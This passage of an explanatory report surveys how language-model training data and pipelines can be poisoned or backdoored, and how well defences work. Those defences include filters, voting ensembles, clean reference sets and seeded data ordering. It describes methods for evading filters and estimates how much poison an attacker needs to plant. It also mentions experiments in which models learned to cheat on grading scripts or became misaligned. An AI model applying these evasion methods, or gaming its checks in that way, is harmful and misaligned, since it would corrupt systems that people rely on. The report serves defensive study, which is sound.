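Blocking known propaganda sites does little when the same text also appears on sites a developer wants to keep. The tax authority could instead admit only hand-picked sources, or keep the web text and use software to find the poisoned documents.

### Corpora built from chosen sources

Developers built the best-known corpora of this kind to avoid copyright problems, not poisoning. *The Common Pile v0.1* (Kandpal, Lester and colleagues, 2025) describes eight terabytes of mainly English text from 30 sources, including research papers, patents, court decisions, old books, Wikipedia and program code. The team included a text only if it was in the public domain or had a licence that lets anyone use, change and share it for any purpose. People often repost other people's work under licences they had no right to grant, so the team also left out sources unless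 it was confident that the licence came from the copyright holder. Filtering and removing duplicates cut the collection to 1.8 terabytes, mainly by discarding code.

In *Common Corpus* (2025), Langlais, Chizhov and colleagues apply similar rules to about two trillion tokens in many languages. More than 407 billion of these tokens come from financial, legal and administrative documents, which would suit a tax authority. A German authority could add the 154 billion tokens of openly licensed text in *The German Commons* (2025).

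Models trained on such text do reasonably well. Kandpal and colleagues trained identical 1.7-billion-parameter models on several corpora, using 28 billion tokens from each. The model trained on their filtered collection averaged 40.8% on seven standard tests, compared with 43.7% for FineWeb and 37.6% for Common Corpus. The tests were in English, and Common Corpus contains much less English, which probably explains part of its lower score.

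The team also trained a 7-billion-parameter model, Comma, on one trillion tokens. It averaged 54.7% on eleven tests, while five web-trained models of the same size, trained on about as much text, averaged between 48.6% and 54.5%. Comma was weaker on common sense and stronger on programming. But Qwen3, with 8 billion parameters and 36 trillion tokens of training text, averaged 71.3%. Choosing sources by licence therefore does little harm to performance at a given size, but the authority would run out of suitably licensed text long before the 27 trillion tokens used for Soofi S.

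### What a copyright rule does for security

The licence rules keep out some attackers. To find openly licensed web pages, Kandpal and colleagues searched 52 Common Crawl snapshots for Creative Commons notices, then checked the 1,000 largest domains by hand and kept 537. An attacker with an obscure website couldn't get past that check by adding a licence notice. Text planted on popular websites would mostly miss Common Corpus too. Langlais and colleagues compared the corpus with the 1,000 largest domains in FineWeb and found that less than 2% of the pages overlapped.

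On many sites, though, an attacker's text meets the copyright rule automatically. Everything on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, has an open licence, whoever wrote it. Comments on GitHub inherit the licence of the project they are about. The table groups Comma's training sources by who can add text to them.

| Kind of source | Share of training text | Who can add text |
|---|---|---|
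| Stack Exchange, public code, GitHub discussions, wikis and chat logs | 43% | Almost anyone |
| Research papers | 34% | Anyone whose paper a journal or archive accepts |
| Government, court and patent documents | 9% | Officials, courts and anyone who files a patent application |
| Web pages from the 537 checked domains | 9% | The sites' owners and sometimes their visitors |
| Textbooks, open-access books, videos, news and other material | 3% | Mostly authors and publishers |
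| Public-domain books | 2% | Only whoever scans or converts them |

GitHub comments are especially exposed to poisoning. The archive that Kandpal and colleagues used doesn't record edits, so the corpus contains each comment as first posted. If someone edits out a malicious instruction a minute later, it stays in the corpus. An attacker gets the same result as with a frontrunning edit to Wikipedia, without having to time the post.

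Some of the text also came through third parties. Stack Exchange stopped publishing its data on the Internet Archive in July 2024, so the team relied largely on copies that volunteers uploaded that December. It also took about 330,000 smaller wikis from volunteers' unofficial copies. *Dynaword* (2025) notes that open collections, including an earlier version of Common Corpus with 500 billion tokens, are hard to reproduce or validate because their processing steps aren't public. A buyer who can't repeat the steps between a library's scan and the released file has to trust whoever carried them out.

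Another drawback of a small corpus is that developers repeat it. Comma's main training stage used Stack Exchange, Wikipedia and the GitHub discussions six times each. If a repeated document has as much effect as a new one, 42 planted documents in those sources would have the same effect as about 250 used once. Souly and colleagues' experiments don't establish whether repetition has that much effect, but Graf and colleagues changed their models' preferences by repeating 40 short questions and answers thousands of times.

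Comma's training also ended with a stage of higher-quality data, 47% of which came from Stack Exchange, public code and Wikimedia's wikis. Hu and colleagues didn't know whether their backdoor would survive such a stage. Comma's final stage would have given an attacker another opportunity to add poisoned data.

The authority could drop everything in the first row of the table. That would leave about 340 billion different tokens, almost half of them from patents. It would also remove most of the text that teaches a model to write code and run commands, which is what the authority wants its agent to do.

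### How much of the poison a filter has to catch

Suppose an attacker plants N poisoned documents and needs K of them to reach the model. To stop the attack, a filter must let through fewer than K, so its recall, the share of poisoned documents it catches, must be higher than 1 − K/N. In Souly and colleagues' experiments, 250 poisoned documents were enough for the attack to work. If K is 250, recall must exceed 90% against 2,500 planted documents and 99% against 25,000. Letting through only 100, a number that failed in those experiments, would require recall of 96% and 99.6%.

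An attacker who knows a filter's recall can therefore compensate by planting more poisoned documents. If the filter catches 98.4% of them, planting about 16,000 would leave 250 in place. In a corpus of a billion documents, those 16,000 would make up only one in 62,500.

Commands may be harder to plant than gibberish, which would make filtering easier. A filter with 90% recall would cut Hu and colleagues' full dose of 500,000 poisoned documents to 50,000, a dose that had almost no effect when the trigger was a rare string. The ordinary file path was a much more effective trigger, but the team didn't test intermediate doses with it, so nobody knows how many of those documents a filter could safely miss.

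A filter's false-positive rate is the share of clean documents that it wrongly removes. At 1%, the filter would discard ten million clean documents out of a billion. That loss would probably be acceptable, since ordinary quality filters remove much more. But staff couldn't check all the discarded documents, because at a minute each, this would take one person 83 working years. If the filter had also caught all of 2,500 planted documents, only about one discarded document in 4,000 would be poisoned, so the authority would be safer but still wouldn't know whether anyone had attacked it.

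### Two detectors with high recall

In *TraceGuard*, Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026) developed a filter for datasets of paired images and text. They reason that poisoned examples can only affect a model by pushing it in the same direction, so the examples should have something in common. For example, an attacker might attach the same phrase to many different pictures. The filter uses an existing model to turn each picture and text into a list of numbers, with similar lists for similar items. It then calculates six measures for each pair, such as whether similar pictures have similar texts and how often the pair's phrases recur elsewhere. It ranks the pairs on these measures and looks for those near the top of several rankings. It also estimates how many pairs to remove, so the user doesn't need to know how much of the data is poisoned.

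Across 19 attacks, the filter caught 98.4% of the poison on average and removed 5.4% of the clean data. The best earlier filter in the comparison caught 46.9% of the poison and removed 23.0% of the clean data. After filtering, 13 of the 19 attacks succeeded at most 1% of the time.

Filters with high recall didn't always stop an attack. In one case the filter caught 91.3% of the poison, but the attack succeeded 93.1% of the time before filtering and 94.0% afterwards. In a separate test of that attack, the team removed only the poisoned examples that the filter had caught, and the attack still succeeded 79% of the time. When the team removed every poisoned example, the rate fell to 1.6%.

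Li and colleagues also let the attacker study the filter. For one attack, using two alternative wordings cut the filter's recall from 100% to 12.7% and raised the attack's success rate after filtering from 1.6% to 16.5%. For another, changing both pictures and wording cut recall to 1%, but also lowered the attack's success rate without any filter from 87.4% to 8.1%. This partly supports the team's reasoning that an attacker has to give up some effectiveness to avoid detection.

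The filter is less promising for rare poison. When the team varied the amount of poison in one attack, the filter missed it at all four levels tested below 5%. Souly and colleagues' 250 poisoned documents made up 0.00016% of their largest corpus. The filter also removed 5% to 10% of the data in clean, single-source datasets and 20% of a clean dataset from mixed sources, which more closely resembles a web corpus.

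Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *GradSentry*, screen text for fine-tuning. For each example, they calculate the gradient, which is the change to the model's weights that the example calls for. They use only the part of the gradient that belongs to the model's output layer. A standard calculation splits it into separate directions with strengths σ₁, σ₂ and so on, and they keep the 16 strongest. They divide each strength by the total to get a share pⱼ, then calculate

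H = −(p₁ log p₁ + … + p₁₆ log p₁₆) / log 16

H is close to 0 if one direction dominates and 1 if all 16 are equally strong. The team expected poisoned examples to score higher because they train the model on both the normal task and the response to the trigger. When the scores form two groups, the filter puts its cut-off in the gap between them.

The filter caught every poisoned example in 16 tests, which combined four question-and-answer datasets with four kinds of trigger, and did so again when the team varied the poisoned share from 1% to 90%. On the hardest dataset, more than 40% of the examples it removed were clean. On datasets without any poison, it removed between 0.06% and 10.6% of the examples. The team then designed an attack against the filter. The attack added ordinary sentences to the question and included part of the correct answer in the response, but the filter still caught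 every poisoned example.

These results are impressive, but the tests were narrow. In all 16, the planted response was an instruction to click on the same kind of malicious link, and the team used that response again when it attacked its own filter. The tests don't show whether the filter would detect a false statement in a technical note. The largest dataset had 5,000 examples, and the team says pretraining needs further study.

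Computing time wouldn't rule out using the filter on a larger corpus. At 20 to 50 milliseconds per example, the 512 chips that trained Soofi S could score a billion short documents in about a day. A bigger difficulty is that the filter needs a model already trained on a lot of text. The authority doesn't have one before pretraining, so it would have to use somebody else's model to decide what its own model could learn.

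### Fluency filters and model judges

Filters did poorly in other recent tests. In *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning*, Furukawa and Oprea (2026) added 100 poisoned examples to 5,040 clean mathematics examples. Their attack had no trigger and taught the model to reveal questions that other people had contributed to the training data. Each poisoned example paired a request for a question on some topic with a suitable question, so it contained nothing false or badly written.

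The researchers tested three programs that look for unusual text, running each on the requests, the responses and both together. They also asked a language model to judge the quality and safety of each example. Five of these ten set-ups found no poison. The most accurate one caught 38.8% of the poison, but nearly two-thirds of the examples it flagged were clean. The language model caught 4.1% of the poison and flagged roughly 5% of the clean examples, so choosing examples at random would have worked about as well.

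The researchers asked the judge about general quality, not about this attack. A judge with better instructions might have done better, but the authority doesn't know which attack to describe.

Wu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks*, tested a filter that removes text that isn't fluent. The filter used GPT-2, a small, older language model, to measure how unpredictable each input was, and it could remove up to 5% of the clean examples. It caught 2.8% of the poison in one task and none in two others, because it removed the most unpredictable inputs and the poisoned inputs were typically more predictable than the clean ones.

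As Wu and colleagues point out, a filter that flagged unusually predictable text might have worked better. In two of the three tasks, a randomly chosen poisoned input was more predictable than a randomly chosen clean one at least 90% of the time. But the team could see this only because it knew which examples were poisoned. A defender without that knowledge would have to guess, and removing the most predictable text from a web corpus would also remove a lot of clear, well-edited writing.

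Rewriting the data helped only against some kinds of poison, as in Graf and colleagues' tests. When three language models paraphrased Wu and colleagues' poisoned examples, every rare-word trigger disappeared, but a trigger based on the topic of AI survived in at least 99.6% of cases. Models trained on the rewritten text still responded to that trigger almost every time.

The study also shows a risk in choosing data by test scores. Wu and colleagues designed their poisoned datasets to raise models' benchmark scores, so that developers would want to use the data. Even when the benchmark was untouched, training on these datasets raised scores by 2 to 37 percentage points and planted backdoors that worked at least 91.7% of the time. Kandpal and colleagues used test scores to decide how often to repeat many of their sources, as developers commonly do, and they could not have detected this kind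 of poison from a rise in scores.

The table compares the filters. The figures for clean data removed in the third and fourth rows are approximate.

| Filter | Data screened | Poison caught | Clean data removed | Attacker who knew the filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TraceGuard, Li and colleagues | Images with text | 98.4% on average | 5.4% on average | Cut recall to between 1% and 13% in the worst cases |
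| GradSentry, Zhao and colleagues | 3,401 to 5,000 questions and answers | 100% | 0.06% to 10.6% where there was no poison | Failed to reduce recall |
| Most accurate unusual-text detector, Furukawa and Oprea | 5,140 mathematics examples | 38.8% | 1.3% | Not tested |
| Language model as judge, Furukawa and Oprea | 5,140 mathematics examples | 4.1% | 5% | Not tested |
| Fluency filter, Wu and colleagues | Three fine-tuning tasks | 0% to 2.8% | Up to 5% | Not tested |

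None of these teams screened a text corpus for pretraining a language model. Li and colleagues filtered pretraining data for eight of their 19 attacks, but the data consisted of image-text pairs. They measured their filter's running time on up to about 600,000 pairs, a tiny set compared with FineWeb. The results are more useful for post-training data, where the authority could combine a filter with reading every example. They don't justify assuming that a filter would achieve the 90% or 99% recall the authority might need on web text.

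### Voting between separately trained models

Another defence tries to limit the effect of any poison that gets through. In *Deep Partition Aggregation* (2021), Levine and Feizi divide the training data into parts, train one model on each part and have the models vote on every answer. They assign each item to a part by its hash, so adding one item can't affect more than one model.

This gives a provable bound. Suppose n₁ models vote for the winning answer and n₂ for the runner-up. At worst, a poisoned document makes one model switch from the winner to the runner-up, which narrows the margin by two votes. If m documents are in m different parts, they can narrow it by at most 2m. The winner is therefore safe as long as

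n₁ − n₂ > 2m

To tolerate 250 documents, the authority would need a margin of more than 500 votes. It would need at least 501 models even if they always agreed. With 1,000 models, at least 751 would have to vote for the same answer if all the others chose the same alternative.

Levine and Feizi tested the method on image classifiers. They could guarantee at least half of their test results against more than 500 added images when classifying handwritten digits, but against only nine when classifying small colour photographs. The photographs are harder to classify, so a model trained on only a small part of the data makes more mistakes, which shrinks the margins.

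The same trade-off would be severe for language models. Dividing FineWeb's 15 trillion tokens among 501 models would leave each with about 30 billion, close to the 28 billion that Kandpal and colleagues used for their small test models. Those models were far too weak to run a tax authority's servers. The authority would also have to run all 501 models for every answer.

Voting works best when there are only a few possible answers, because two good models rarely write the same paragraph and two correct commands can look different. The authority could have one model propose a command and the others vote on whether it is safe to run. The bound would then apply to the vote, though each voter would still need enough training to recognise a dangerous command.

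Levine and Feizi's bound is probably too pessimistic, because it assumes a single poisoned document can take over a model. If it takes about 250 to take over each model, as Souly and colleagues' results suggest, a much smaller group of models would help. With 11 models, an attacker would need to get 250 documents into each of at least six parts of the training data to control a majority, or 1,500 in total. If the documents landed at random, they would be spread over all 11 parts, and the attacker would need about 2,750. Each model could still train on 1.4 trillion tokens of FineWeb, more than Comma had. This protection is less certain than the bound, which holds however the attack works, because it depends on how many documents an attack needs.

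### Starting from a clean set

Many defences need a small set of clean data to compare everything else with. Zeng, Pan and colleagues examined five of these defences in *Meta-Sift* (2023) and found that performance fell sharply when less than 1% of the supposedly clean set was poisoned. The researchers also tested ways to pick a clean set out of a contaminated dataset. Neither human inspection nor existing software was accurate enough, and many attempts did worse than choosing at random.

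To find items that don't fit the rest, their own method trains a model on part of the data and keeps only those other items that the model predicts well. In their tests, it kept only clean items under a wide range of attacks. But they worked with image classifiers, where a poisoned picture often has a label that a clean model wouldn't predict. In a technical note like those of Hu and colleagues, only a few words about a file path and a command might be hard to predict, and the rest would read like any other note.

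When poison is very rare, the authority may be able to get a clean set simply by sampling at random. If an attacker has planted 2,500 documents among a billion, a random sample of 10,000 has a 97.5% chance of containing none of them. With 500,000 planted documents, the sample would contain about five. Using a clean sample to filter the remaining data is harder, because it provides examples only of ordinary text, and the most effective poison in Hu and colleagues' experiments looked ordinary.

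The authority could get a more reliable clean set from books printed before 1929, because they were written before language models existed and so can't have been intended to poison one. But those books contain no file paths or server commands, so a filter based on them would flag modern technical writing as suspicious.

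## Training data that passes inspection and still changes the model

A model can learn things from its training data that no document states. If the tax authority had someone who could read all 15 trillion tokens of FineWeb and understand every sentence, that would solve the problem of scale, but the reader could still miss some poison.

### Cats in hats

Many defences look for poisoned examples that don't fit the rest of the data. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) questioned this approach. A statistician can safely discard outliers when there is a good description of normal data, such as a bell curve. Nobody has such a description for photographs, and web text is no easier to describe.

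Researchers pasted computer-generated hats onto pictures of cats in ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. The labels were still correct, but models trained on the altered collection tended to label pictures of other things "cat" when the researchers added a hat. Even when a model is trained on the unaltered collection, adding a tennis ball to a picture of something else can make the model label it "tennis ball". This works just like a backdoor, although nobody planted it.

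The same problem arises with text. Suppose 300 documents in the authority's corpus link a certain file path to a certain installation command. A software company may really have designed its product that way, or an attacker may have invented the product and written all 300 documents. If the words are the same in both cases, any method that looks only at the corpus must treat both cases the same way, so it will either discard honest documentation or keep the attacker's documents. To do better, the authority needs to know something that isn't in the text, such as whether the company exists, or assume something about how attackers behave.

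Khaddaj and colleagues argue that every defence relies on some assumption, and that an attack can get past the defence by breaking it. Some filters assume that poisoned and clean examples form separate groups in a model's internal representation, but an attacker who knows this can design poisoned examples that blend in with the clean ones. Others assume that the trigger is small, but it can be a larger object, such as a hat. Levine and Feizi's voting method assumes that a good model needs only patterns that appear in many examples, but real models also learn a lot from rare patterns.

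### Assuming that the backdoor is the strongest pattern

Khaddaj and colleagues propose a different assumption, that the trigger is the strongest feature in the data. A feature is any yes-or-no property of an input, such as "contains a hat". Let g(k) be how strongly models favour the labelled answer, on average, for examples with the feature that they haven't seen, when k of their training examples have it. The strength of the feature is

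s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k)

which is the effect of adding one more such example. Without any poison, a backdoor doesn't work, so g starts low. With all the poison it works well, so g ends high and must rise steeply somewhere in between. If some other feature were stronger, it would make a better trigger than the attacker's, and a defender would have no reason to remove the attacker's and leave the other one.

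This assumption lets the team prove that its method can find the poison. If the trigger is stronger than any other equally common feature by a large enough margin, and the team can estimate each training example's influence accurately, the poisoned examples are the only solution to a search problem. An exact search takes too long, so the team uses an approximate one.

They tested the method on eight attacks against classifiers of small photographs, with 1.5% to 10% of the images poisoned. Without a defence, the models correctly classified 10.7% to 75.6% of the images with triggers. After the team removed the most suspicious tenth of the training images (a fifth in one experiment), the models correctly classified 83.1% to 85.1%. Accuracy on clean images fell by 1.6 to 3.3 percentage points.

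In one of the eight experiments, the assumption failed at first. The team had estimated each feature's strength by training on random halves of the data, and these halves probably contained so much poison that a little more made no difference. The method worked once the team trained on 30% of the data instead. But they could diagnose the problem because they knew which images were poisoned, and the authority wouldn't know which of its documents were.

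The method also takes far too much computation to use on a large language model. Each experiment required training 100,000 models. Soofi S took seven weeks to train, so 100,000 runs in sequence would take more than 13,000 years. Other methods can estimate influence with less computation, but the authority would still have to hope that no innocent pattern in its corpus was stronger than the backdoor.

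### A preference hidden in lists of numbers

In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported that a model can pick up a trait from training data in which a reader would notice no sign of it. They called this subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) describes the main experiment. Cloud and colleagues instructed a model, the teacher, to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They filtered out anything that referred to the trait and trained another copy of the same model, the student, on the rest. The student then preferred owls too. The effect also occurs when the teacher writes code or reasoning instead of numbers.

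Some of the signal can lie in how often the teacher uses each number. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) replaced the numbers in such lists with random draws that matched only the frequencies of the teacher's first numbers. The new lists still passed on between 40% and 92% of the original effect in three versions of Pythia with 160 million parameters, and between 5% and 36% in four larger models from another family. Someone who knew the usual frequencies might notice a change, but couldn't tell from the frequencies that it had anything to do with an animal.

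Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem that helps explain why the effect is strongest when teacher and student start from the same model. The argument is simplest if the student learns by reducing the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's. Suppose both models start with the same weights, and the teacher's weights then change by a small amount Δ. On any input, the two models' outputs now differ by about JΔ, where J is a table of how much each output changes with each weight. One small training step moves the student's weights in the direction JᵀJΔ. The overlap between this step and the teacher's change is

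Δ · JᵀJΔ = ‖JΔ‖² ≥ 0

The overlap is a square, so it can't be negative, and the step never moves the student away from the teacher's change. If the outputs differ at all, the step moves the student partly towards that change, even when the input has nothing to do with owls. If the student starts from different weights, its J is different, so the overlap is no longer a square and could be negative.

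The theorem covers only the first training step, as *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) points out, but real training takes many. Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, tested multi-step training on a small classifier of handwritten digits with three extra outputs unrelated to digits. The student was trained only to copy the teacher's extra outputs on images of random noise, yet it went on to classify 55.3% of real digits correctly. Its training steps overlapped only slightly with the direction that improved digit recognition, but the overlap was positive about 78% of the time. The researchers could remove the overlapping part from each step only because they knew which hidden ability to look for. When they did, accuracy fell to 10.1%, about the level of guessing.

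### How much depends on a shared starting point

Blank and colleagues found that an instruction to love owls shifts the teacher's internal activity in a consistent direction, and that training on the teacher's numbers shifts the student's in a similar direction. When they cancelled the teacher's shift while it wrote the numbers, the students picked up almost none of the preference. Different models represent the same idea in different directions, which would explain why the effect transfers poorly between them.

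Tang and colleagues showed that a student model can pick up a teacher's preference for an animal by training on numbers the teacher generated, even when the two models started from different weights. When teacher and student were the same Pythia model, 97% of students ended up with a stronger preference for the teacher's animal than any student in a comparison group trained on an unbiased model's numbers. The median gain among those students was 35.3 percentage points. When the two models had different starting weights and had seen their pretraining data in a different order, only 19% of students did, with a median gain of 0.8 points. The largest gain in this second group was 61.1 points, so a different starting point makes a strong effect unlikely but doesn't rule it out. Some of the strongest transfers between different Pythia models came after long training that also damaged the student's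 general language ability.

The effect can be fragile even between copies of one model. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) studied students trained with LoRA, a fine-tuning method that saves computing resources by leaving the original weights unchanged and training a small addition to them. In one test, a student mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers before training. After training, the rate was 50.4% when the student had the same standing instructions as in training, but only 12.9% when it had none. The effect disappeared when the team trained all the weights, but Tang and colleagues found it in a small Pythia model trained that way.

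If reading the data doesn't help, the authority could try to trace a behaviour back to the examples that caused it. *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?* (Weckbecker, Jena and colleagues, 2026) tested several ways of doing this. In one model with a planted preference for dogs, training on only the 30% of examples that the best method ranked highest produced the full effect. It worked less well for elephants, and in another model it could barely separate influential examples from the rest, except for dogs. These methods also need questions that bring out the behaviour and a model that already shows it, so they are more useful for investigating a known problem than for vetting a new dataset.

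Other work suggests that data checks can fail in more realistic settings. In *Phantom Transfer* (2026), Draganov, Dur and colleagues found that a hidden preference could pass between different model families and survive every data-level check they tested. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (October 2026), Balcells Obeso and colleagues at Anthropic showed that training data can pass safety screening and still make a model misaligned.

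### A phrase that is nowhere in the corpus

Even if the authority somehow learned an attacker's trigger, a search of the corpus might not find it. In *Winter Soldier*, Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues (2025) taught models to respond to a secret prompt with a secret answer, without putting that prompt and answer anywhere in the corpus. They wanted dataset owners to be able to prove that somebody had trained on their data.

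They did this by searching for text that would change a model's weights in nearly the same direction as the secret would. They added this text to the corpus and trained new models of 135 million to 1.4 billion parameters from random weights. Less than 0.005% of the training tokens were poisoned, which would be at most 500,000 tokens for the largest model. That model ranked the secret tokens among its 20 most likely predictions so often that an unpoisoned model would have about a 1 in 10⁵⁵ chance of doing as well. Its scores on standard benchmarks didn't fall noticeably.

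The reader would have noticed this poison, though, because it was mostly gibberish, and could have thrown it out without working out what it did. A standard quality filter rated all of it as low quality. The authority's real filters might be less reliable, since a page of tarpit nonsense got into FineWeb.

The attack also needed more knowledge than the one Hu and colleagues simulated. Bouaziz and colleagues assumed that the attacker knew the model's basic design and how it divided text into tokens. The attacker had to train a similar model to create the poison, although poison made with a model of one size worked on models of other sizes. The secret answers were random tokens, and the team didn't test whether they would survive post-training or whether the method could plant a useful command.

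### Clean data that activates the poison

If the authority were unsure about one of its datasets, it might train a small model on that dataset alone and check how the model behaves. If nothing seemed wrong, it could mix the dataset with a larger amount of vetted data as a further precaution. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) found that this mixing could create a backdoor that the separate test would have missed.

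In the main experiment, a teacher model told to answer only in German wrote 5,000 lists of numbers in response to requests from a user called Michael. A student model trained on these lists never answered in German. The team then added 100,000 lists that the same teacher had written for other users without the German instruction. A student trained on the mixture answered in German 72.0% of the time when a request mentioned Michael, and never otherwise. Longer training doesn't explain this, because a student trained on only the original 5,000 lists for the same number of steps still didn't answer in German.

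Data that passes inspection can also change a model without subliminal learning. Clarke and colleagues also used 600 examples in which a user named Michael asked for a bird's name and got one that went out of use long ago. A model trained only on these wrote like someone from the 19th century in 8.1% of its answers to Michael. Adding 20,000 examples in which other users got current bird names raised the figure to 71.9%, though the team found that the language model judging the answers was lenient. In a third test, the poisoned examples showed an assistant cheating on tasks when instructed to care only about passing the grading script. Adding examples of honest behavior under a normal instruction raised the rate of misaligned answers under the grading-script instruction from 6.7% to 15.7%.

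Clarke and colleagues suggest that the model learns from the clean data what to associate with the planted behaviour. In the poisoned lists, Michael's name and the number task always appear together, and the model mostly links German to the task. It therefore doesn't use German in ordinary conversation, which doesn't involve the task. The clean lists show the task without any influence from the German instruction, which leaves the name as the only explanation for the German.

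They express this in a simple formula for the share L of the teacher's behaviour that the student shows when it meets the trigger:

L = 1 / (1 + c/nₚ + c/(a + q·n꜀))

Here nₚ and n꜀ are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q runs from 0 for unrelated clean data to 1 for clean data that matches the poison except for the trigger. The constants a and c measure how hard it is for training to link the behaviour to the task and to the trigger, respectively. With 5,000 poisoned examples and the team's illustrative values of a = 50 and c = 1,500, L is about 0.03 without clean data. Adding 100,000 clean examples raises L to 0.76 if they closely match the poison, but leaves it at 0.03 if they are unrelated.

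The experiments mostly fit this pattern. General instruction data had no such effect in the German and bird-name tests, although one general dataset raised the misalignment rate slightly, to 9.7%. Removing the names from all the examples eliminated the German effect. Clarke and colleagues therefore suggest standardising features that identify a source, such as its templates, before mixing datasets, but they haven't tested this as a defence.

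Here the clean data made a backdoor appear, which is another reason to doubt the advice from NSA and its partners to outnumber poisoned examples with clean ones. The authority should therefore test a model trained on the final mixture as well as models trained on each dataset separately. It would still need to include the trigger in its tests to detect the backdoor.

### Which of these effects could reach a newly trained model

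Most of these experiments used conditions that would be hard for an outsider to create in a large pretraining corpus. The table shows where each team found its effect.

| Effect | Training stage | Poisoned share of the data | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference passed on through numbers, Tang and colleagues | Fine-tuning | All of it | Much stronger if both models start from the same weights |
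| Preference passed between model families, Draganov and colleagues | Fine-tuning | All of it in the main tests | A large poisoned share |
| Secret phrase absent from the corpus, Bouaziz and colleagues | Pretraining from scratch | Less than 0.005% | Specially optimised text that reads as gibberish |
| German backdoor activated by clean data, Clarke and colleagues | Fine-tuning | About 0.5% or more with 100,000 clean examples | A trigger and closely matching clean data |

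Only Bouaziz and colleagues showed their effect in a language model pretrained from scratch. An authority that starts from random weights doesn't share a starting point with any existing teacher, which should greatly weaken subliminal learning. Draganov and colleagues found that their effect depended on the poisoned share of the data rather than the number of poisoned examples, so adding clean data should weaken it. Clarke and colleagues' effect also weakened when they added so much clean data that an average training step included less than one poisoned example. A few hundred poisoned documents in a web corpus would be far below that level.

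The poison that Souly and colleagues and Hu and colleagues used in pretraining was visible in the text, though without outside knowledge even a perfect reader might have accepted Hu and colleagues' rule about the file path as genuine. On present evidence, the authority's main problem with pretraining data is still that it can't read it all or check every claim, and invisible signals are a smaller risk.

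Post-training data is more exposed to the effects in the table, because there is much less of it and a single source can supply a large share. Someone who read all the examples would have a good chance of spotting a malicious command. But if another model wrote the examples, reading them might not reveal a preference they passed on, especially if that model and the authority's model started from the same weights.

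## What else a retraining run has to trust

Even if the tax authority obtained a perfectly clean corpus, its new model could still contain a backdoor, because the authority needs software, hardware and usually other models to turn that corpus into weights. Programmers have known about a version of this problem since 1984.

### Clean source code, compromised program

Programmers write source code, which people can read, and a program called a compiler translates it into machine code, which a computer runs. In *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, Thompson (1984) described altering a Unix compiler so that, when it translated the login program, it added a secret password that would let him log in as any user. The login program's source code showed no trace of the password, but anyone who read the compiler's source code would have found the change.

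The compiler was written in its own language, so its developers used each version to compile the next. Thompson added a second alteration that recognised the compiler's own source code and inserted both alterations when compiling it. After compiling this version once, he could delete the alterations from the source. The compromised compiler would still turn clean compiler source code into another compromised compiler, and clean login source code into a compromised login program, so reading all the source code of both programs would not reveal the alterations.

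In training, the corpus corresponds to the source code, the weights to the machine code, and the training system to the compiler. To tamper with the training system, an attacker needs access to the authority's machines or to one of its suppliers, not just the ability to post a comment on a blog. Most people who write on the web don't have that access. But attackers do get into suppliers. *ImpNet* (Clifford, Shumailov and colleagues, 2022) mentions a malicious component that ended up in PyTorch, a training framework with over 15 million downloads in a month.

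### The order of the examples

Training software feeds examples to the model in small groups called batches and adjusts the weights after each one. Let w be the weights, g₁ and g₂ the gradients for two batches, and η the learning rate. After batch 1 and then batch 2, the weights are approximately

w − η(g₁ + g₂) + η²H₂g₁

where H₂ describes how the second batch's gradient changes as the weights move. If the batches swap places, the last term becomes η²H₁g₂. The difference is small, but a training run has many thousands of steps.

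In *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2021) planted a backdoor in an image classifier by controlling only which clean examples went into each batch. They looked for ordinary images whose combined gradient resembled that of poisoned ones. Every image and label was genuine, so inspecting the dataset would not have revealed the attack. The backdoor trigger worked 91% of the time on average if the attacker could see the model and 68% if not, compared with 99% for poisoning with altered images.

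The backdoor test used small photographs, and it isn't clear how well the attack would work on a large language model. Shumailov and colleagues expect it to become more effective as datasets grow, because the attacker has more examples to choose from. In other experiments, the effect of data order varied widely. In one experiment in *The Order Is The Message* (2026), models reached 99.5% accuracy with two fixed orders and 0.30% with a random order of the same data. But in *Let the Neurons Die* (2026), choosing up to 100 of the 60,000 examples to come first reduced accuracy only modestly.

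The authority can protect itself by generating the order from a random seed, a starting number that determines all of a program's apparently random choices. If it draws the seed publicly after fixing the corpus, nobody can choose a convenient order in advance.

### The network's design

An authority that discards a vendor's weights might still reuse the vendor's architecture, the design of how the network's parts connect. In *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks* (2022), Bober-Irizar, Shumailov and colleagues hid a backdoor in the architecture by adding a connection that carried the input image directly to a fixed trigger detector late in the network. The detector had no weights for training to change. It had almost no effect on ordinary images but disrupted the network when the trigger appeared.

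The team then retrained the network from random weights on photographs of celebrities. With the trigger present, accuracy fell to chance, and the model labelled everyone Will Smith. Two other backdoors, which the team had put in the weights, disappeared. The experiment therefore supports retraining as a way to remove a vendor's backdoor, but only if the buyer also replaces the vendor's architecture.

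This backdoor could make the model wrong but couldn't make it give a particular wrong answer. It also needed an unusual connection that a reviewer could look for, although the team warns that the connection would be harder to find in networks designed by software. The 2025 survey *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* reports that later attacks can leak one user's outputs to another when a server processes their requests together.

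The code that implements an architecture can also do harm directly. *Secret Stealing Attacks on Local LLM Fine-Tuning through Supply-Chain Model Code Backdoors* (2026) describes model code that finds and captures secrets in private data during fine-tuning, which would matter to an organisation that trains on tax records.

### The compiler that prepares the model

Before using a finished model, developers often run it through a compiler that translates it into efficient instructions for a particular chip. Clifford and colleagues altered such a compiler so that it added a backdoor. The trigger always worked, and other inputs gave the usual results. Checking the data, the architecture or the trained weights could not have revealed this backdoor, because it didn't exist yet. Tests of the compiled model would probably have missed it too, since the text trigger didn't occur anywhere in Wikipedia.

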